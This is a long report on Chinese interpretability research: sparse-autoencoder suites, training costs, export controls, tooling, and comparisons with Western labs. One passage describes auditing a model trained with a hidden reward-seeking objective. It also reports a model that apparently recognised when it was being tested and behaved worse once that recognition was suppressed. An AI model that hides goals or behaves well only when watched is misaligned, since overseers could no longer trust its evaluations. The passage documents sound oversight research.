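ByteDance's study of what experts specialise in used Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models Qwen-Scope covers. ByteDance's SAEs have eight times as many features as the widest in Qwen-Scope, but they describe the output of the experts at three layers, while Alibaba's cover the residual stream at all 48. Researchers could use the two sets together, finding a feature for repetition or for Chinese in the residual stream and then checking which experts write it. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab took part in the study of how circuits for new facts form. Both studies aimed to explain how models work, whereas Alibaba has tried to turn its features into training methods.

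## What do compute, software and access to models limit?

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained dictionaries for models with 30 billion parameters, while most university groups in China have trained none. Limited computing power only partly explains this difference. Training a single SAE takes little compute by the standards of AI research, but a university would struggle to get enough for a complete suite for a large model.

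### What a suite costs

Storage is the first problem, because activations take up far more space than the text they are computed from. A token of English text averages about 4 bytes. The activation that Llama-3.1-8B computes for that token at one point in the model has 4,096 entries of 2 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes. Two terabytes of disk therefore hold the activations of only about 244 million tokens at one point. OpenMOSS trained each of its later Llama Scope R1 dictionaries on 800 million tokens. As text, these take up about 3.2 gigabytes, but their activations would fill 6.6 terabytes for one layer and 210 terabytes for all 32.

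Llama Scope's SAEs are also large, with about 172 billion parameters in total, more than 20 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B itself. Each of the 128 wide SAEs has 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 features, so its encoder and decoder together have 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 parameters, or about 1.07 billion. Each of the 128 narrow SAEs has a quarter as many.

For computation, a common rule of thumb is that running a network takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. Training an SAE on a language model then takes roughly

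operations per token ≈ 2N + 6P

where N is the number of parameters in the part of the language model that has to run, and P is the number in the SAE. For an SAE at Llama's last layer, the first term is about 16 billion. The second is 6.4 billion for a wide dictionary and 1.6 billion for a narrow one. Most of the work is running Llama, not training the SAE.

Suppose a team trains all 256 dictionaries on 800 million tokens each and reruns Llama up to the relevant layer for each one. This would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or about 5,500 hours on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2020, running at 40 percent of its top speed. A server with eight A100s would take about a month. *FADE* (2025), a study of how to describe features, assumes that an A100 rents for one dollar per hour. At that price, the whole suite would cost about $5,500.

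Real projects take more GPU time. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that training on about 100 million tokens with a one-billion-parameter model took 7.91 hours on a single A800. At that speed, 256 runs of 800 million tokens would take about 16,000 GPU-hours, on a model an eighth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the difference comes from the extra backward pass through the language model in *ScopeSAE*'s method, but few research teams reach 40 percent of a chip's top speed. With failed runs and tuning included, a suite like Llama Scope probably takes tens of thousands of GPU-hours.

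After training a sparse autoencoder, researchers who want to find out what its features mean still have to run the model over a lot of text and collect the passages that activate each feature most. In *FADE*, this step took an estimated 4,920 GPU-hours across all the experiments, nearly as much as the optimistic estimate for training Llama Scope.

### Generating activations during training

OpenMOSS avoided the storage problem by never saving the activations. Llama processes a batch of text only up to the point where the SAE needs its activations. These go into a buffer in memory, where activations from many documents are shuffled together. The SAE trains on a batch from the buffer, the batch is discarded, and Llama refills the buffer. Shuffling matters because tokens from the same document resemble one another, so a batch from a single cookery page would push the SAE towards cookery. DeepMind's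 Lieberum and colleagues, who did save their activations, shuffled about a million at a time.

When the team used several GPUs, each one held a full copy of Llama but only part of the SAE. The copies of Llama can process different texts independently. Each GPU then scores the activations against its own share of the features, and the GPUs add up their partial reconstructions:

x̂ = (part from GPU 1) + (part from GPU 2) + … + c

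For a batch of 4,096 activations at 32-bit precision, each partial reconstruction takes up 67 megabytes. If every GPU held the whole SAE instead, they would have to combine 4.3 gigabytes of gradients at every step for a wide dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues also split all but their smallest SAEs across chips for the same reason.

He and colleagues report that a single A100 can train an SAE on a model of this size. Llama takes about 16 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision. A wide SAE takes about 17, because the usual optimizer stores four 4-byte numbers per parameter. An 80-gigabyte A100 has room for both and a large buffer.

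A team that doesn't save activations has to generate the same ones twice to train sparse autoencoders of two widths at the same point in a model. Saving them avoids this but requires enough disk space. DeepMind saved its activations because it found that storing them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them one more time.

Each team's choice probably suited its circumstances. DeepMind released more than 2,000 SAEs, counting about five sparsity levels for each of the 400 in the main release, and wanted to retrain them at will, so it could use each saved activation many times. OpenMOSS trained only two widths per point, and TopK let it set the sparsity in advance instead of trying several penalties.

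Saving activations also requires fast disks. He and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2 terabytes of storage and a reading speed of at least 500 megabytes per second. At that speed, a training run would read all 2 terabytes in 67 minutes. DeepMind needed more than a gigabyte per second for one SAE on Gemma 2 9B, and built a system of shared servers so that several training runs could use the same data. Lieberum and colleagues write that generating activations during training is better when disk space is limited, disks are slow, or a team knows its settings beforehand. At least one of these conditions usually applies to a university.

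OpenMOSS's arrangement works only if a copy of the model fits on each GPU. At 16-bit precision, an 80-gigabyte card can hold a model of about 30 billion parameters together with a wide SAE. For a larger model, a team has to split the language model across GPUs as well. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and would not fit on a server with eight such cards even at 8 bits per parameter. That may be why OpenMOSS built its R1 dictionaries for the distilled 8-billion-parameter version, although anyone can download the full model.

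### The company suites

Lieberum and colleagues put Gemma Scope's compute at over 20 percent of that used to train GPT-3, and Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15 percent of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. Both figures come to roughly 6.5 × 10²² operations, about 25 times the optimistic estimate for Llama Scope. DeepMind trained many more SAEs and used far more text for each. It also stored activations at 32-bit precision, so the activations from one point in Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens. For the successor, Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes and trained more than a trillion parameters.

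Alibaba's suite is closer in size to Fudan's. Its largest set is for Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers and 5,120 dimensions. Each SAE in the set has 81,920 features and about 0.84 billion parameters. A group of 64 SAEs therefore has 54 billion parameters, and the two groups (for K = 50 and K = 100) together have 107 billion, about four times as many as the model. By the same calculation, all 14 groups in the suite have about 253 billion.

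| Suite | Dictionary parameters | Activations on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope (2024) | About 172 billion | None, generated during training |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Hundreds of billions | About 20 pebibytes |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Over 1 trillion | About 110 petabytes |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | About 253 billion | No figure published |

Since Alibaba trained on only half a billion tokens, the SAE updates for the entire suite would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, which a well-equipped university could manage. Running the language models takes more compute. A full pass through Qwen3.5-27B takes about 54 billion operations per token, compared with 5 billion to train one SAE. Feeding all 64 SAEs from the same pass would save a great deal of compute, but would require either many GPUs at once or about 330 terabytes of disk. The account of the training in *Qwen-Scope* doesn't mention hardware,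 so it is unclear which approach Alibaba took or what it spent.

Using a finished dictionary takes very little compute by comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope on one 40-gigabyte A100, and Gemma 2 9B with a wide dictionary on one 48-gigabyte workstation card. The encoder, the only part of an SAE needed to read features, used 0.9 gigabytes. *HalluSAE* (2026), which looks for signs of hallucination in all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, used eight RTX 4090 consumer gaming cards and loaded the SAEs one layer at a time to save memory.

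This matters more for universities than any improvement in training. Lieberum et al. said they released Gemma Scope because research outside industry is "limited by the high cost of training a comprehensive suite of SAEs". He et al. likewise describe their method as better suited to academic research than the approach of industrial labs. Both groups contrast universities with companies rather than China with the West.

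### Software and hosting

OpenMOSS's software library Llamascopium, formerly called Language-Model-SAEs among other names, trains SAEs, transcoders, Lorsa layers and crosscoders. It can split both models and dictionaries across GPUs and includes a web interface for viewing features.

OpenMOSS's library, Llamascopium, grew out of Western open-source work. OpenMOSS says that SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs, inspired much of the design, and that Llamascopium "heavily relies" on TransformerLens, which gives researchers access to a model's internal activations. Llamascopium can load dictionaries in the SAELens format, including Gemma Scope 2, and can convert its own ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs to that format. OpenMOSS does not list Lorsa layers or crosscoders, the team's most original tools, among the types it can convert, so anyone who wants to use them has to learn Llamascopium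 or write a conversion.

Researchers can easily miss a release that common software supports poorly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAELens to load Llama Scope's SAEs for MLP outputs. That version of SAELens could not load transcoders, and the paper reports no known public transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama Scope had included 64 since 2024. A year later, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used them. The fix required no extra compute and would probably have taken a few days of programming.

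Llamascopium also runs on Ascend chips, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's, if the user installs an additional set of packages. Most interpretability code is written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. According to Tom's Hardware, most Chinese AI chips don't support CUDA, so moving code to them takes extra work. Ascend support is one of the few parts of the toolchain that address this specifically Chinese problem. The examples in OpenMOSS's documentation still use CUDA.

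It is unknown how well Ascend works for training SAEs. The documentation gives no speeds, and neither Llama Scope nor Qwen-Scope comes with evidence that anyone has trained a full suite on Huawei chips. An SAE should be fairly easy to move to Ascend, since it mostly multiplies large matrices. TopK may be harder, because it has to find the 50 largest of 131,072 scores for every token, and a slow implementation could take longer than the multiplication. A published training run on both kinds of chip would settle the question.

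Chinese teams host their work on the same platforms as everyone else. OpenMOSS's dictionaries are on Hugging Face, the American site where most researchers share models, and people can explore them on Neuronpedia. Alibaba put Qwen-Scope on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, its own equivalent. The ModelScope copy is useful because Hugging Face became difficult to reach from mainland China in 2023, and it would remain available in China if Hugging Face removed the files. Neuronpedia would be harder to replace because its search, labels and circuit graphs run on servers that someone has to pay for.

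### Export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for China with slower connections between chips. The US blocked that version too in 2023. The slower connections hardly affect the training of one SAE on one GPU, as in the *ScopeSAE* run. They matter more when a team has to split a large language model across many chips, because the chips then exchange data constantly.

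In January 2026, the US relaxed its chip export controls somewhat. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider applications to export the Nvidia H200 and similar chips case by case. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments to China and Macau at 50 percent of the amount of the same product sold for use in the United States. A testing laboratory must inspect every shipment, and buyers must prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.

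Washington approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips by November, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China, without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent.

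Renting chips abroad has also become harder. In May, the US made clear that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). A further rule took effect on 16 November. It requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify the end users, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences, because the US suspects that chips pass through these countries to others.

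These rules target the training of advanced AI models, which takes vastly more compute than training an SAE. With 10,000 H200s at 40 percent of their top speed, a company could do the operations in the optimistic Llama Scope estimate in about ten minutes. Even if the true number of operations were ten times higher, they would take less than two hours. The controls therefore can't stop a large Chinese company from training dictionaries, but they can make it less willing to, because interpretability work takes time on scarce chips that the company could use to train or serve its products.

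The effect on universities is harder to judge. The ten approved buyers are companies, so a university has to use older chips, buy domestic ones or rent newer ones. It is unclear whether the November rule will affect a lab that rents eight GPUs in Singapore. A shortage probably raises rental prices in China, but the published interpretability work includes no price comparisons.

### What university labs can afford

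There seem to be no public figures for the GPU budgets of interpretability groups at Chinese universities. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says there is no clear data on China's total AI compute either, but describes it as a mixture of Huawei and older Nvidia chips.

Fudan's partners on Llama Scope included the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own language models, and the team may well have used the laboratory's computers. Most other university groups studied models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and trained no dictionaries. This may reflect a shortage of compute, though American academics make similar choices. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, also studied models of this size, using dictionaries that others had trained. A group may also study neurons or attention heads because they suit its question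 better.

Separating the effect of being in China from the effect of being in a university would require comparing labs of similar size inside and outside China, including what they pay per GPU-hour and how long they wait for access. Without such data, the best-supported conclusion is that the cost of a suite of sparse autoencoders limits universities everywhere, and that export controls may make the problem worse in China by an unknown amount.

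### American models as labellers

Most studies of SAE features use a language model to label them, and Chinese teams have often used American models. OpenMOSS used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and ByteDance used GPT-5.5.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking access for developers there in July 2024, three months before Llama Scope appeared, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Researchers in these studies still obtained access, perhaps through a cloud provider or colleagues abroad. But a lab that depends on such access could lose it mid-project, and its new labels would then not be comparable with the old ones.

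Cost is probably the greater obstacle to labelling whole dictionaries, and it is one reason teams label only samples. If each label takes 2,000 tokens, mostly for the passages the model has to read, labelling Llama Scope's 21 million features would take 42 billion tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, that would cost $42,000, several times the optimistic estimate of the rental cost for training.

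Open models remove the access problem, but labelling features with them can still take a lot of compute. Heap and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama to write their labels. Labelling all of Llama Scope's features with a model of that size would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, more than twice the training estimate. A smaller model would need less compute but might write worse labels. Since Chinese companies release strong open models themselves, losing access to GPT or Claude would be inconvenient for this work but would not stop it.

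### Which models researchers can open

Interpretability research requires access to a model's weights, so the choice of model matters more than in most AI research. In 2024, OpenMOSS depended on Meta for Llama, and Boyi Deng's team depended on Google for Gemma. Both companies attach conditions to their models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* lists Llama 3.1 under Meta's community licence and Gemma under Google's terms of use, but the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0.

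Chinese researchers can now use Chinese models with more permissive licences than those of the American models they started with. OpenMOSS moved to Qwen3-1.7B for its complete replacement models, and ByteDance studied Qwen3-30B-A3B. Researchers outside China benefit too, since they download the same files. Alibaba's terms for the Qwen-Scope dictionaries are more restrictive than its terms for the Qwen3 models, but a company concerned about those terms could train its own dictionaries.

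Some questions can't be answered with a model's weights alone. Without Alibaba's pretraining text, an outside team's SAEs for Qwen might miss features that are common in that text but rare on the public web. Studying how features form also requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved throughout its training. OpenMOSS did its study of feature formation on the older Pythia models, whose checkpoints and training data are public. If Alibaba released checkpoints and a sample of the pretraining text for even one small Qwen model, researchers could repeat that study on a modern model.

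Almost no one outside the companies that own closed models such as Claude and GPT can read those models' activations. This limits most universities in California as well as those in Shanghai. Only the owners can decide to train dictionaries on these models.

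## Is the gap with Western interpretability research closing?

The companies that own those closed models also do more interpretability research than any single American or Chinese university. Comparing China with the West therefore mixes a difference between countries with a difference between universities and companies. Fudan is roughly level with Western universities and usually some months behind Anthropic. Chinese companies are much further behind American ones.

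### Dates of comparable work

OpenMOSS publishes a dated list of its releases, so they can be paired with the nearest Western work. The table also includes Alibaba's suite for comparison.

| Subject | Western work | Chinese work | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing circuits with transcoders | Dunefsky and colleagues, June 2024 | OpenMOSS's linear graphs, May 2024 | Fudan about 4 weeks earlier |
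| SAEs for every layer of an open model | Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Llama Scope, October 2024 | Under 3 months |
| Crosscoders | Anthropic's first note, October 2024 | OpenMOSS's study of pre-training, September 2025 | 11 months |
| Sparse substitutes for attention | Anthropic's replacement layer, 2025 | Lorsa, April 2025 | About the same time |
| Circuit graphs from replacement models | Attribution graphs, March 2025 | Complete replacement models, February 2026 | Almost 11 months |
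| A company's SAEs for its own open models | Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Qwen-Scope, April 2026 | Almost 21 months |

OpenMOSS was early in using transcoders to trace circuits but did not invent transcoders. Ge and colleagues describe transcoders as "a variant" of SAEs and present only the tracing method as their own.

After each of the two intervals of about 11 months, OpenMOSS published work that extended Anthropic's method rather than just reproducing it. It used a crosscoder to study how features form during training, and in the same month a team from EPFL in Switzerland and Boston University published *Crosscoding Through Time* on the same question. On this method, Fudan was about 11 months behind Anthropic but level with Western academics. The complete replacement models also go beyond Anthropic's first attribution graphs because they include attention, although Anthropic had by then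 found its own way to explain attention in its graphs.

The intervals between Fudan's results and Anthropic's were shorter in 2024 than afterwards, but they don't show a trend because the tasks were different. Training SAEs with a known method takes mostly engineering and compute, while building the complete replacement models first required a new kind of attention layer. Llama Scope also came out so soon after Gemma Scope that OpenMOSS had probably begun work on it before DeepMind published.

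News of Western work reaches Chinese researchers quickly. Cammarata posted his essay against superposition on 15 October 2026, and DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reported it in Chinese the next morning. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a two-week visit in July 2026, describes a large Chinese technology company whose AI agent reads American discussions of AI safety and reports on them every day.

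### Who invented what

The basic tools, including SAEs for language models, crosscoders and attribution graphs, came from outside China. OpenMOSS's library supports two other designs from Anthropic, the cross-layer transcoder and the "mixture of linear transforms", which replaces an MLP with many small linear maps and uses only a few for each token.

Lorsa has the best claim to be an original Chinese method. Anthropic had the same basic idea but could not make it work well. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues write that they "hit significant ML difficulties". The layer was hard to scale to many heads, and the team had no clear measure for choosing among the many possible loss functions. They concluded that the approach could probably work, but not easily, and turned to smaller experiments. Their note cites *Circuit Tracing*, so it dates from late March 2025 at the earliest.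 Lorsa appeared on 29 April, and neither team is likely to have copied the other.

Anthropic used penalties to push each attention head towards reading and writing few dimensions, while OpenMOSS's Lorsa fixes the number at one. This and Lorsa's other simplifications, TopK and shared queries and keys, probably explain much of its success.

The smaller experiments at Anthropic support the premise behind Lorsa. Jermyn and colleagues trained "multitoken transcoders" with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Each feature moves between tokens along its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers allowed each feature only one head, the transcoders needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. If each head did separate jobs, that restriction should have made little difference. This is better evidence for attention superposition than OpenMOSS's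 count of Lorsa heads that spread over several original heads, because it does not depend on an arbitrary cut-off.

The researchers also trained one SAE on the attention values of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with two separate SAEs. At equal error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features. Some attention features therefore seem to extend over several layers. Fudan's Lorsa replaces one layer at a time, so it would split these features into pieces.

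Other Chinese groups have mostly improved existing methods. One example is *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University, with co-authors in Hong Kong and Singapore. It examines why searches for circuits give different answers on different runs. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, like an OR gate. Removing the first changes nothing, so the search deletes it. Removing the second then ruins the answer, so the search keeps it. Testing them in the other order would keep the other head, and either way the published circuit lacks half of the mechanism. This problem affects any method that deletes parts one at a time, including those used in some of the Chinese studies of facts and refusal. To find the parts that ordinary searches miss, the team's method describes a circuit as a combination of AND, OR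 and "ADDER" gates.

### Who uses the Chinese tools?

Leading machine-learning conferences accept interpretability papers from Chinese labs. ICLR accepted OpenMOSS's comparison of Pythia and Mamba in 2025 and its Lorsa and crosscoder papers in 2026. NeurIPS accepted the Xi'an paper in 2025. Acceptance shows that reviewers found the papers sound and new, but not that anyone uses the methods.

Researchers outside China have run experiments on Llama Scope's dictionaries in at least four studies: the two American studies on probes and on reasoning features; *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, led from Tohoku University in Japan; and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The true number is certainly higher, but nobody seems to have published a count.

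These four studies each test a general claim about dictionaries on several models, and use Llama Scope to include Llama without training anything. None of them develops Fudan's training method further, and most of their conclusions are unfavourable to SAEs. Still, Llama Scope has reduced "the need for redundant SAE training", which was part of the reason He and colleagues released it.

There seems to be no published study from outside China that builds on Lorsa yet, and the lack of a converter to common formats may be part of the reason. The clearest sign of interest is that in April 2026, ten weeks after OpenMOSS announced its circuit graphs, Lin and colleagues added them to Neuronpedia, a site where many researchers look for tools. The same update let circuit-tracer, an open-source program for attribution graphs, load transcoders trained at Meta, so a Chinese university's method appeared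 on the site alongside an American company's.

Qwen-Scope has been public for only seven months. Delisle and Tan measured how well its SAEs reconstruct activations. Zhuo and colleagues cite Qwen-Scope, but they work at ByteDance and in Shanghai, so their paper is not evidence of use abroad.

Foreign researchers use Chinese models far more readily than Chinese interpretability tools. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), from the American interpretability company Goodfire, studies Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The paper could not simply have used Qwen-Scope's SAEs, which cover only earlier models, and it argues against learned dictionaries in any case. Community projects on Neuronpedia also use Qwen models as standard test models, along with Llama and Gemma.

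Personal links are weaker. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole field published in November, lists 17 affiliations, from Oxford and MIT to Anthropic and the research nonprofit EleutherAI, and none is in mainland China. This absence matters because newcomers use surveys to learn which problems and papers are important, though the affiliations don't show how much Chinese work the survey discusses.

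### How many researchers and papers?

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks AI safety in China, provides the best figures, though they cover all of AI safety. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month over the preceding half-year, named 11 key research groups, and judged interpretability work more limited than work in other directions. By early 2025, its *AI Safety in China #19* listed mechanistic interpretability among the subjects of notable new Chinese papers.

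Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 safety papers a month by mid-2026, according to the podcast Cognitive Revolution, which describes this as more than a tenfold rise from a couple a month in 2023. The rise is about fourfold from the 15 a month in Concordia's own 2024 report, which is still fast for just over two years. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce anywhere from 50 to a few hundred a month. If the lower end is right, China has already caught up in quantity.

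None of these sources gives the number of papers that concern interpretability. Labenz says that such work is growing and names two examples from March 2026. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* is about the difference between how well a model behaves on the surface and what it represents internally. *SafeSeek* is an attempt at a general method for locating the circuits behind safe behaviour. Labenz also says that many Chinese safety papers are close counterparts of earlier Western ones. That fits the record in interpretability, where Chinese groups have more often extended a Western method than started a new line of research.

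At least eight mainland institutions have published research on the inner workings of language models since 2024: Fudan, Tsinghua, Zhejiang, Renmin, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Xi'an Jiaotong universities, the University of Science and Technology of China, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Most have contributed separate studies, but OpenMOSS has kept releasing dictionaries, software and follow-up papers, so much of the Chinese work in this area comes from a single university team.

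Western universities don't have many teams like OpenMOSS either, but the West has organisations that work between universities and companies. Neuronpedia hosts features for everyone, volunteers maintain SAELens, and fellowships bring students into company research. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, for instance, has two authors, one of whom was at Georgia Tech and in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Labenz found no comparable nonprofit sector in China, where universities do the equivalent work. A Chinese student can download the same tools but has fewer ways to work on a problem that no professor or company has chosen. A new AI safety hub at Tsinghua, whose launch Labenz attended in July 2026, is meant to send students abroad and bring in foreign researchers, which may help.

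### Do developers use interpretability to decide whether a model is safe?

Anthropic has the clearest public record here. In an experiment it published in March 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden objective, to produce whatever answers its scoring systems would rate highly, and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and SAE features were among the tools that helped. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, describes a test on a real product. The model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested, so it might have behaved well only for that reason. The researchers suppressed internal representations related to this recognition and repeated the tests. In some cases the model then behaved worse, which a test of the unaltered model would not have revealed.

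These examples matter more for a comparison with China than another set of SAEs would, because they affect what a company knows before it releases a model. Most of them come from one company, and interpretability provided part of the evidence but did not decide the release.

There is no well-known public example of a Chinese developer doing the same, though some may do so without publishing it. Labenz says that only five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations, and a company that doesn't publish its evaluations won't describe the interpretability work behind them. Alibaba has published uses of Qwen-Scope that deal with toxic text, training data and faults such as repetition, but none that check for hidden goals or for signs that a model behaves differently in tests.

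Regulation may explain part of the difference. Labenz points out that Chinese rules apply to the service a company offers rather than to the model itself. A company can comply by filtering what users see, and then has little reason to examine the model's activations. This could change as developers make their release decisions more formal. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran headlines about a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance, which already has people who train SAEs.

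### The change of direction in the West

While Chinese groups were adopting SAEs, the Western companies that had developed them became less committed to them. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give SAE research lower priority. In its tests, simple probes on raw activations had recognised harmful requests better than SAE probes, especially when the requests differed from the training examples. DeepMind still released another set of dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, later that year. By 2026, Anthropic's team had also turned towards nearer-term safety work. Barez and colleagues now list the search for a complete mechanistic understanding as only one of six orientations in the field. Another is "pragmatic" interpretability, which starts from a safety task and uses whatever method helps.

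Some newer tools describe a model's activations in sentences, whereas an SAE gives a researcher 50 feature numbers to look up. Activation oracles, announced on Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. Neuronpedia now also offers natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into text from which it should be possible to rebuild the activation. Sentences are easier to use than feature numbers but harder to trust, because a fluent model can describe something that isn't there. Rebuilding the activation is a partial check, since an invented description should produce a poor reconstruction.

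The argument for returning to neurons, which predates Cammarata's essay, challenges the Chinese work more directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are already mixed together, instead of the neurons' own activations. They had also used a noisier estimate of how much each part contributes.

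*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* asks what transcoders add to the neurons that a model already has. In most recent models, a neuron computes

a = σ(g) u

where g and u are the dot products of the incoming activation with two weight vectors. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. When g is large and positive,

a ≈ g u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

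so the neuron is strongly positive for inputs that point along the sum of its two weight vectors, and strongly negative for inputs along their difference. One neuron therefore acts as two features, and some apparently polysemantic neurons may just be doing one thing when positive and another when negative.

The researchers then compared these neurons with the features of 13 public transcoders. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron, which can't happen by chance in spaces this large. Neuron features were a minority of each dictionary, but on average they fired more than ten times as often as the others. They accounted for about half of all feature activity in the late layers of many models, and for 58 to 83 percent in the Gemma 3 family.

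If half of a transcoder's features in those layers are copies of neurons, training it is partly wasted effort. The researchers argue that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from the MLP, partly because other features tend not to reappear when training starts from a different random seed. Their counts support this less well for wide dictionaries. Neuron features made up 78 percent of the features that reappeared with a dictionary of 32,000 features, but only 48 percent with a dictionary of a million.

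Transcoders still reconstruct the MLP's output more accurately than neurons do, and they are much better at representing specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 such phrases, the researchers picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron and looked at the text that activated each one most. The transcoder feature fired on the right phrase 76 percent of the time, and the neuron almost never did. But the model's predictions stay closer to the original when it keeps only its most active neurons, with a small trained correction to their output, than when it uses transcoders.

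Tigges and colleagues make the most ambitious case for neurons. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations in each run, which raised the prediction loss by 2.9 percent. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test was fairly easy, because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, the researchers removed the neuron and used its description to simulate it, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. But the simulation covered only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several functions. The objection that larger models need many more neurons per token also remains unanswered.

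### What this means for groups that invested in SAEs

The neuron results concern MLP layers, so they affect OpenMOSS and Alibaba differently. For OpenMOSS, they cast doubt on the transcoders in its complete replacement models. In the Anthropic comparison, circuit graphs made from neurons explained more of the model's computation than graphs made from TopK transcoders with 10 to 100 active features per token, but less than graphs made from Gemma Scope's transcoders. If OpenMOSS's transcoders perform like the other TopK transcoders, the team might do as well using neurons in the MLP layers and avoid half of the training.

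Lorsa would still be useful after that change. An attention layer has only a few dozen heads, so researchers have no ready-made set of thousands of small units to go back to. The neuron argument may even make Lorsa more valuable, because attention would then be the part of the model that most needs a learned substitute. Lorsa will have alternatives, however. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that no single tool will win. He expects researchers to read neurons in the MLP layers, split attention weights into parts, and describe the residual stream with small groups of dimensions instead of single directions.

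Alibaba's Qwen-Scope SAEs take the residual stream as input, which has no neurons. A feature for Chinese can combine contributions from neurons in many layers, so a list of neurons wouldn't directly replace it. A simple difference between average activations, which also needs no dictionary, is still the more serious alternative to Qwen-Scope.

Chinese university groups may gain most from the change. Researchers at Peking, Renmin and Tsinghua universities were already studying neurons when the field considered them a dead end. Every open model includes its neurons, so a lab that could never afford a suite of SAEs can study those of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The expensive part is now describing the neurons. Goodfire used AI agents that run experiments for this, but strong Chinese models could do that work. The new methods might also help explain old results, such as the Tsinghua safety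 neurons that seemed to promote food words and brackets. Goodfire's approach involves tracing which parts of the network drive a neuron and which parts use its output, which may reveal a function that the promoted words do not.

Chinese groups have also started to look beyond SAEs. In August 2026, 网易's *至知研究院提出大模型可解释性新路线* (2026) reported that the Zhizhi research institute had proposed decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations, at less than 1 percent of the data cost. Few Western researchers were working on weights then either, so a Chinese group was exploring an alternative before the autumn's arguments about neurons.

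### The case for closing and the case against

People who think the gap is closing can cite Lorsa, a university team's working method for a problem on which Anthropic had got stuck. They can also argue that the field is moving towards Chinese strengths, because the open models researchers favour increasingly come from Alibaba and neuron methods need less compute than dictionaries. Alibaba also has those models' training data and checkpoints, so it could study how their features form in a way that no Western university can, but it has published no such study so far.

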